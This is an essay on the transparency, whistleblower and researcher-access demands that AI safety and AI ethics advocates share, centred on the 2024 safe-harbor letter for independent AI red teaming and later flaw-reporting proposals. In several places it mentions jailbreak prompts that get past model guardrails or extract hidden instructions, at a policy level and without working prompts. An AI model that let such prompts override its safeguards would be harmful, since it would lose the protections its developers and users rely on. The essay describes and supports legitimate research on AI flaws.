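# Transparency, whistleblower protection and researcher access as shared demands of AI safety and AI ethics advocates

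## AI safety advocates, AI ethics advocates and the demands they share

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) know far more about their systems than outsiders do. They choose the training data, run most of the tests and decide which results to publish, and they can bind their employees to secrecy by contract. Since about 2020, a loose collection of researchers, campaigners and legislators has tried to change that. They have asked companies to disclose more, accept outside audits and let independent researchers examine AI systems without fear of a lawsuit. They have also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, the employees who report dangers or wrongdoing.

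Two groups have pressed these demands but disagree, sometimes bitterly, about why the demands matter. AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, meaning disasters up to human extinction. AI ethics advocates worry mainly about harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, abuse of workers and misuse of data. These labels are the most convenient ones available, but neither is neutral. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the quarrel, points out that a biased algorithm is a safety matter for the people it harms, and that some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are in the camp that worries about the far future.

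### What each group fears

AI safety advocates worry most about losing control of AI systems. A developer might specify a system's goal imprecisely, and the system might become capable enough to pursue the wrong goal despite efforts to stop it. Researchers call the task of getting the goals right the alignment problem. Many safety advocates also fear misuse, since a model that can explain chemistry might help someone make a weapon. Goudarzi (2023) reported that in May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

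AI ethics advocates start from systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or cameras that match faces for the police. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 research papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from the safety literature, and compared their contents. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the plight of people who cannot appeal against an automated decision. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and of backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Both fields worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. (The same authors sort the fields' dealings with each other into four modes, from open confrontation to joint work on shared problems.)

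The groups also have different origins. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and out of the social study of science and technology. Some of the problems safety advocates work on go back to mid-twentieth-century control theory, but many of the advocates came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

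A disagreement about probability underlies the cultural differences between safety and ethics advocates, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies it as arguably the main one. Safety advocates generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that people cannot control. Ethics advocates think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. If the chance is substantial, work on biased software can look futile in the face of a much larger danger. If it is negligible, grants for preventing extinction use money that could have helped people whom AI is hurting today, and companies that warn of their own products' dangerous power are advertising those products.

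Personal grievances worsened relations between the two camps. Some ethics researchers had lost jobs for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that later invested heavily in alignment. They had also struggled for funding while the safety camp's ideas gained attention in governments. Safety advocates had endured years of ridicule. Critics dismissed large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, as "spicy autocorrect", and some traced the concern with extinction to racism or eugenics.

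### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel became widely visible in March 2023. On 14 March OpenAI released its new language model, GPT-4, with a 98-page report that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) singled out the paragraph giving those reasons the same day, and many people in the field found it alarming. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the safety reason in particular. She wanted the public to understand why it matters to know what data goes into a model, according to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*.

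The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They warned of floods of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people.

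The letter also proposed regulation that would have made sense without a pause. The signatories wanted outside experts to audit the laboratories' safety protocols. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, liability when AI causes harm, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic text and images from real ones. The signatories' motives varied. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed a sample of early signatories and found that some had signed to hurry slow-moving policymakers along.

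The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental costs and built-in biases of large language models. Its listed authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). All four published a formal reply on 31 March.

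*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. It noted that its writers had proposed some of them, including watermarking, two years earlier. But it said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a passage that Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. It warned instead of exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, which PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. It called for laws requiring disclosure, and its opening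 summary asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The two sides disagreed about less than their tone suggests. Both wanted binding rules for the companies, and both wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic media. The letter's signatories asked for outside audits, and the critics who replied asked for transparency, which auditors need anyway. They disagreed mainly about the pause and the reasoning behind it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter cited, defended that reasoning by arguing that it is prudent to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would have dire consequences. The critics thought this drew attention away from harms that were already happening.

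The Future of Life Institute denied that it was ignoring the harms that AI of any capability causes. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter*, its staff listed discrimination, damage to workers and concentrated economic power among those harms, and thanked the scholars who study them. In October of that year, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, published a joint letter asking for three US policies against both present and future harms.

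Neither side gave up its main position. In August 2023, Bender called for regulation grounded in research on real harms, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. According to the net.wars review *The AI Con*, Bender's later book of the same name, written with Alex Hanna, still dismissed the safety advocates' scenarios as fake and still urged readers to press for transparency. Mitchell (2024), *Oversight of AI*, written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, gave transparency its own section and included a policy suggestion. The Future of Life Institute, meanwhile, went from demanding a pause to demanding a prohibition. Its 2025 statement asked governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter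 #65* described the signatories, who included religious leaders and politicians of left and right, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

### What makes a demand procedural

A procedural demand concerns who must disclose, who must test or who may speak, and does not settle which risk matters most. The demand for a six-month pause was not procedural, because it makes little sense to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless you think they pose some special danger. A prohibition on superintelligence and a ban on facial recognition also depend on views about particular risks, and the latter offers little to someone who worries only about extinction. But people can support mandatory audits even if they have no idea, or a mistaken idea, of what the auditors will find.

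*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), published two years before the letters, offered a theory of how such support might work. It drew on the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who disagree about principles set the disagreement aside and agree on what to do. According to Stix and Maas, the disagreement must look intractable, at least for now, and some shared practical problem must be urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about partly in this way. They expected that people with near-term and long-term worries about AI could agree on norms for publishing risky research, for example, or on limits to military uses.

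AI ethics and AI safety advocates can support the same disclosure law without believing in each other's problems, as long as they agree that developers should not keep test results to themselves. Such a law could oblige a developer to publish, with each new model, the tests it ran, how it ran them and what they showed. For example, a developer might run two tests. In one, its staff give the model thousands of pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and count how often the model prefers the name that sounds white. In the other, they ask the model for help with each step of making a nerve agent, and chemists judge whether the answers would be of any use. An ethics advocate could take the first result to a regulator or to an employer considering buying the model. A safety advocate could take the second and ask why the developer released the model at all.

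Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want more rigorous evaluations. Ethics researchers want them to promote fair outcomes, while safety researchers want them to catch misuse, poor performance and uncontrollable capabilities.

The example also shows how such an agreement can end. The law covers only the tests that the company chose to run. If legislators then make some tests compulsory, they have to choose which ones, and that restarts the old argument about which risk matters most. If they required tests only for dangers that could kill large numbers of people, the ethics advocate would get nothing from the requirement.

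Stix and Maas foresaw some of this, warning that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it is a stopgap which may cut short a debate worth having. Their worst case is an agreement on words alone. If everyone endorses "responsible AI" but nobody has to do anything, the two groups have stopped arguing without gaining any policy.

Disclosure has weaknesses, whichever group demands it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares rules on training data with US nutrition labels. It finds a gap between what companies must disclose and the means of checking whether the disclosures are accurate, and another between compliance and the results the rules were meant to bring. In the example above, the developer might publish a flattering figure that no outsider can check, or an accurate one that no regulator has the power to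 act on.

### Arnold and Toner's list

In August 2024, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set out a programme that both groups could support. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that "doomers" and "ethicists", as they called the two groups, were helping the industry by attacking each other. Both thought that AI posed serious risks and that government should regulate it. While they fought, technology companies and investors told Washington that regulation would stifle innovation and hand the lead to China. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had stalled. Arnold and Toner noted that the industry's supporters treated their critics alike, citing a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading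 "The Enemy".

It is hard to say how much the feud hurt efforts to regulate AI. Industry would have lobbied against regulation anyway, and Arnold and Toner concede that passing it over industry's objections was always going to be difficult. They do not point to a bill that failed because of the feud. A few historical cases support the argument that division weakens advocates. Stix and Maas recall that nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in 2003 and missed a chance to engage politicians in the responsible development of their field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty. These cases were picked to illustrate the argument, so they make it plausible but do not prove it.

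Arnold and Toner proposed six policies that each group could support for its own reasons:

- **Public expertise.** Government should pay technical staff better, hire them faster and fund the agencies that oversee AI, so that companies cannot outrun or manipulate their regulators.
- **Measurement.** Government should invest in the science of testing AI. Developers mostly relied on ad hoc red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm, and this produced few figures that anyone could reproduce or compare.
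- **Third-party audits.** Outside auditors should check products and risk management. Federal agencies could require certification for at least some of the AI they buy, and a public body could supervise the auditors, as one already does for financial audits.
- **Incident tracking.** A public system, with government money and powers of investigation, should record cases in which AI does harm. Volunteers were doing this from public reports.
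- **Disclosure.** Developers of AI that affects people's rights or safety should reveal such things as their training data, internal test results and risk management practices.
- **Liability.** The law should make clear who pays when AI causes harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

Audits, incident tracking and disclosure fit the definition of procedural demands well, but some of the other shared demands are not procedural. Liability rules determine who bears the cost of a harm, and better salaries for civil servants are a budget matter.

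Arnold and Toner's list of six policies does not include whistleblower protection or access for outside researchers. The omission is a little odd, because their article opens by mentioning AI whistleblowers speaking out. They do not explain it, though they do say that the list is not a comprehensive agenda. Both missing demands are procedural, since they concern who may speak and who may test. Unlike the six policies, they protect particular people, who may have offended a powerful company and may belong to the other camp.

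### When an alliance counts as durable

Many people who work on AI belong to neither group, or to both. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, for example, worried about both catastrophe and present-day systems. The pause letter cited a paper she co-wrote, which argued that AI already in wide use could worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war. She agreed with parts of the letter but objected to its use of her work, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that the political left and right each include people on both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI. When someone who already shares both sets of worries signs a joint letter, the signature is rather weak evidence that the two groups can work together.

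An alliance between them is durable if it meets three tests:

1. **Repetition.** The same people or groups act together more than once.
2. **Support for the other side's people.** Each side defends members of the other, for instance when a company dismisses or threatens one of them.
3. **A lasting joint result.** The cooperation leaves behind a law or an institution that both sides support.

The test of repetition is there because signing a letter takes little effort. The joint letter of October 2023 showed that the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice could agree on a text, but one letter passes none of the tests. Defending the other side's people is harder, because it means risking credibility for someone whose views one may have publicly called alarmist or short-sighted. The test of a joint result guards against mistaking a coincidence for an alliance, since two groups can support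 the same bill, even a good one, without ever working on it together.

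## The 2024 open letter for a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation

Independent evaluators, whom the developer neither employs nor selects, can choose their own tests, while a disclosure law only lets outsiders read the results of tests the developer chose to run. On 5 March 2024 a group of researchers, most of them at American universities, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop punishing independent evaluators. They wanted a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and a technical safe harbor, a promise not to close their accounts. Both requests are procedural, since neither depends on which danger a researcher is looking for.

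### How a test can cost a researcher the account

Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech requires asking it for hate speech, which the company's usage policy almost certainly forbids. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper that accompanied the letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited many of the tests that reveal flaws. The companies wrote these terms to deter people who want the hate speech, but the rules apply equally to people testing whether the model will produce it.

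A user who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, which are a contract. The company may then close the account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, or it may sue. Losing an account is a serious penalty because the best-known AI models require one and show their output only to the user who asked for it. By contrast, anyone can study a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public. A researcher who loses access also can't continue any other project that relied on the same model.

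Two American statutes add to the legal risk for independent evaluators. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows a company to sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it granted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Some violations of either law are crimes. In 2024 it was unclear how far these laws applied to someone who tricks a chatbot with a clever prompt, but researchers had some reason to worry. Security researchers had already faced legal threats under the CFAA, and in February 2024 OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

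Reid Southen, an artist who works in film, was one of the paper's 23 authors and supplied its best-documented case. He found that Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney's terms already warned people whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". After Southen first reported his results, Midjourney banned him. It also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against anyone who used the service to try to infringe intellectual property. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

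Longpre and his co-authors also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld the details to protect the researchers. Their evidence that the rules deter research is weaker, since it comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They described putting off projects, choosing milder tests (text instead of disturbing images, for example) and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without an account. Longpre and his co-authors admit that their sample leaves out everyone who gave up before starting. Those people matter most for estimating how much research the rules prevented, so the conversations are evidence of a problem but can't establish its size.

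### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that a company could adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, the company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone doing good-faith research within its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for outsiders who probe a system and report what they find. It would not bring claims under section 1201, would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and would waive any of its terms that prohibited it. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

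A company can waive only its own claims, however. It cannot prevent a prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The authors wanted governments to issue guidance on those cases.

The technical safe harbor covers researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would not restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it. It would explain suspensions, review them on appeal and reinstate anyone wrongly suspended. The letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), also asked for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies could not choose their own evaluators.

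Several companies already ran access programmes, but "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes these as a poor substitute for independent access. Applicants with friends at the company seemed to do better, and others might never receive a reply.

In return, researchers would accept duties that security testers already follow:

- They test only the systems that the policy covers.
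- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law.
- They do not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy.
- If a flaw exposes other people's data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

Good faith is judged afterwards, by what the researcher did. Suppose two people use the same prompt to get a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. One reports the prompt to the company that day and tells no one else until the company has had time to respond. The other posts the prompt and the instructions on a forum. The safe harbor would protect only the first person.

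Meta and Anthropic offered some protection to security researchers in early 2024, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would have had to rely on its goodwill. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was ending this discretion.

They compared the policies of seven developers:

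| Developer | Protection for people who test its models | Gives users some reason for blocking them | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
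| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permits stress tests if testers report harmful output, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |

OpenAI's entry partly reflects the campaign. The company read an early draft of the paper and, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was the clearest concession the authors won from a developer, and it came before the letter was public. They thought the new wording ambiguous, and OpenAI did not answer their email asking what exemptions from its usage policy researchers had. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the comparison, concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

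Leading AI developers had already made a similar pledge at the White House in July 2023, promising to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to people studying other kinds of harm.

### Models from computer security and social media

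Computer security had a similar dispute earlier. For years, people who reported holes in software risked being sued. Many companies now publish disclosure policies and pay "bug bounties" for reports. Security researchers also won an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

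These protections fit AI badly because they mostly cover security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. A chatbot that gives worse advice to people with certain names may be working as its engineers built it, without any security flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore extended the idea of good-faith research to cover any behaviour that a usage policy forbids.

Their other model came from research on social media, where platforms had used their terms of service against outside investigators. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In January 2022, lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, proposed a safe harbor for journalists and researchers who study platforms. Protection would depend on how people did the research, not who they were.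 The institute later published the letter's launch announcement, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which the organisers acknowledged the resemblance.

The Knight proposal called for protection in law, while the AI letter asked companies for voluntary commitments. Companies could adopt these faster because no legislature had to act, but a company could also rewrite its policy later.

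AI ethics advocates had also argued for something similar. In a 2022 report, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, examined whether bug bounties could work for algorithmic harms. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) cited that report when it endorsed the letter, which an ARVA member had helped write. ARVA hoped that companies would learn how to use reports of harm to make repairs, and that this would lead to deeper changes.

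### Who signed

More than 100 people had signed the letter by the day of the launch, and the total later passed 350. Early signatories included Deb Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in commercial facial analysis; Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI policy; and Julia Angwin, a journalist who led a well-known investigation of racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Renée DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, also signed early.

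People from other professions also helped write the paper. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois worked on security and had helped show that GPT-4 could hack some websites on its own. Southen brought the perspective of artists, who wanted to know whether image generators were copying their work. Goldman's *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* described the proposal as protection for researchers, journalists and artists.

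Few prominent AI safety advocates helped launch or publicise the letter. None of the early signatories named above is known mainly for warning about extinction. The paper's 23 authors were mostly from universities, and none listed an affiliation with an organisation set up mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. But they thanked Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two alignment researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for comments on the paper. They also included AI help with weapons of mass destruction in their list of dangers that outsiders should test for, along with bias, privacy leaks and fraud.

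The demand suited both AI safety and AI ethics advocates, but people from AI ethics, computer security and academic machine learning did most of the work, possibly in part because the letter concerned models already on sale. People who fear losing control of an AI system want to examine it before release, perhaps during training, and a promise not to close customers' accounts would not help them do that.

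### Would a safe harbor shelter malicious users?

The obvious objection is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone who wants a bomb recipe could ask for it, cite the safe harbor and keep their account.

The objection has little force against the legal promise. A person who keeps the recipe, or passes it to a friend, breaks the conditions and loses protection. Acts that were already illegal stay illegal, and the company can still enforce its rules against everyone else. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service would hardly deter someone planning a bombing, and is much more likely to frighten a graduate student.

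Protecting researchers from account suspension is harder than protecting them from legal action. A court can review someone's conduct a year later, but a company has to decide right away whether to suspend a suspicious user. If it waits for proof of bad faith, the user may already have obtained harmful instructions. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from impostors is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor, and they propose two ways to address it.

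Under one arrangement, the company lets trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who gets access. Each body receives its own access keys and is responsible for any misuse the company traces to those keys. Meta had already tried a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

In the other proposal, researchers register their projects in advance, giving their names, goals, timetable and the forbidden topics they expect to cover. When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check whether the user belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the forbidden requests match the registered plan, and whether the user has broken the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses the account can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer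 who must decide within about 30 days.

Registration would stop most impostors, but it would also exclude some of the people the letter was meant to help. Southen listed no institution on the paper, and an artist in his position, or a freelance journalist, would probably fail the first check. The Knight Institute's principle was that protection should depend on conduct rather than identity, and registration partly gives that up for security. I think this is the main drawback of the technical safe harbor, and the paper does not resolve it.

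Strict enforcement of the terms of service also does harm. Malicious users ignore the terms, so enforcement mostly keeps honest people from investigating flaws that others are already exploiting. Longpre and colleagues note that nobody has measured whether this does more harm than the occasional malicious user posing as a researcher would, and they call for empirical work on the trade-off.

### The copyright exemption

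While the letter was gathering signatures, some of its organisers were trying to change the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) noted that the exemption would also have covered sharing the methods and findings.

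HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, supported the request and soon widened it to cover other harmful outputs. In its first draft, the council used the safety advocates' term, "AI alignment research". A group of academics that included Longpre and his co-author Kevin Klyman proposed "trustworthiness" instead because it was more common and broader, and the council agreed.

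In August 2024 the Hacking Policy Council (2024) told the Copyright Office that the large number of signatories to the open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of the research. Groups representing app developers, the owners of creative works and the licensors of the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition, arguing that the exemption was far too broad and that contracts rather than technical locks were stopping the researchers.

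Shira Perlmutter, the Register, largely accepted the point about contracts and recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. Her reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were not hostile to the research, which she considered valuable and probably non-infringing. But an exemption can help only if section 1201 is what stands in the way, and she found that it was not. She took the supposed locks in turn:

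- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password. That may break the terms of service, but most district courts have held that it does not circumvent a lock.
- **Rate limits.** Companies cap how fast a user can send requests. A program that waits before trying again is complying with the cap.
- **Guardrails.** Developers train models to refuse some requests and add filters to catch others. A "jailbreak" prompt, worded to get past these defences, goes through the system like any other prompt.

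Perlmutter also examined Southen's case and found it unpersuasive as evidence about copyright law. Southen had finished his project despite the bans, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. She asked for a concrete example of research that the section had stopped and found none in the record. She also quoted Longpre and colleagues against the petition, which they supported, because they had written that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions.

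One of Perlmutter's findings supports the idea that the demand is procedural. The record included a study that tried jailbreak prompts on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, including hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and political lobbying, and the researchers' techniques hardly varied with the kind of harm. Perlmutter was therefore willing to treat trustworthiness research as one broad category, even though the original petition had mentioned only bias.

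The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought a jailbreak that made a model reveal its hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and it gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared the law. Perlmutter replied that those statements were vague. She also had reservations about authorising people to use companies' servers without permission, given the risk of abuse and the cost of running the models.

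The petition's supporters did not get the exemption, but her reasons may still help researchers. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out that if a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using these common techniques, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office in reply. Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still be liable, and the decision did not affect the CFAA.

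If section 1201 was never much of a threat to ordinary testing, the legal safe harbor in the 2024 proposal was worth somewhat less than the proposal suggested, and the technical one was worth more. Southen's trouble came from a company closing accounts, which it could do without going to court.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

Researchers protected by a safe harbor still need somewhere to send their results. In March 2025, many of the people behind the open letter published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors that added a reporting system to the letter's request for protection. Longpre and Appel (2025) explained the need for this system in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: some researchers who found flaws told nobody, and others told only one developer, although the same trick often works on several companies' models.

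Researchers designed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The person reporting identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and states which policy it violates. For bad outputs, the form should also say how often they appear. One racist answer in ten thousand attempts calls for a different response from one in three, and a screenshot of the answer doesn't show how often it occurs.

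The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. If a researcher found a prompt that made one company's chatbot encourage self-harm, for example, the centre would pass the report to that company, to other developers whose models might share the flaw, and to businesses with products built on those models. It would allow a set period for repairs before telling the public. This partly addresses the worry about malicious users, because publishing a flaw as soon as one company has fixed it can expose other companies' customers.

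Developers would offer a legal safe harbor, accept anonymous reports and extend their bug bounties beyond security. Longpre and Appel observed that many companies offered only an email address.

The 2025 paper came from a broader group than the 2024 paper, with ties to 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne, Mozilla and the child-protection group Thorn. They also included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute with roots in effective altruism that works largely on the risks of advanced AI. HackerOne had taken part in a workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and Cohen and Sherrets described the paper as building on those discussions (*HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). Longpre presented the proposal in April 2025 at an event run by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research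 (*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, 2025).

The joint paper is better evidence of cooperation than the letter's signatures because a joint paper takes months to write. Longpre and several colleagues had also made the same demand twice, with more help from the safety side the second time. Google and Microsoft employees were among the paper's authors, but that did not commit either company to the plan.

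### What companies offered in 2026

On 20 January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) published the nearest thing to an industry-wide safe harbor, a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers could adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers sued by third parties. These commitments are close to the legal promises that Longpre and colleagues had drafted two years earlier.

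The framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. The announcement also did not mention restoring suspended accounts, the protection Southen had needed.

Under *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's older policy for security research, extortion is never good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree about a less obvious case, they should look to common practice in the field. This is better for the researcher than letting the company decide alone, but there is no independent judge.

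Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the framework was needed because the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which had reassured security researchers, did not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked for further guidance but received none.

The largest developers still tightly controlled outside testing at that point. OpenAI vetted a network of outside testers and decided which of them to commission and for what. Some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to its separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asked researchers to coordinate with the company before publishing. In June 2026 OpenAI still invited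 outsiders to report security flaws and offered rewards through its bug bounty.

Invited testers can do useful work, but the developer selects them, so they are not independent evaluators in the letter's sense. Two years of campaigning had produced a ready-made legal text and a wider scope for OpenAI's safe harbor, but protection for independent testing was still not a normal condition of selling an AI model.

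### A legal right of access in Europe

The European Union has gone further for online platforms. Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

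If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Otherwise it must comply. A separate paragraph gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

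Unlike the American proposal, Article 40 does not rely on a company's consent. A regulator decides which researchers qualify, so the platform cannot favour friendly ones. But its approval process excludes most people like Southen, for the same reason that the registration scheme might.

Article 40 is also less neutral than a safe harbor about which risks researchers can study. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which the law describes in terms that include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of children. Most of these are closer to the concerns of AI ethics advocates than to fears of losing control of advanced AI.

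Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not authorize adversarial testing. It applies to an AI chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a service the Commission has designated as very large. A university team could use it to obtain records of how a platform's recommendations spread false medical advice. But if the team tried to make a chatbot invent such advice, Article 40 would not stop the developer from closing the team's account.

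## Model cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

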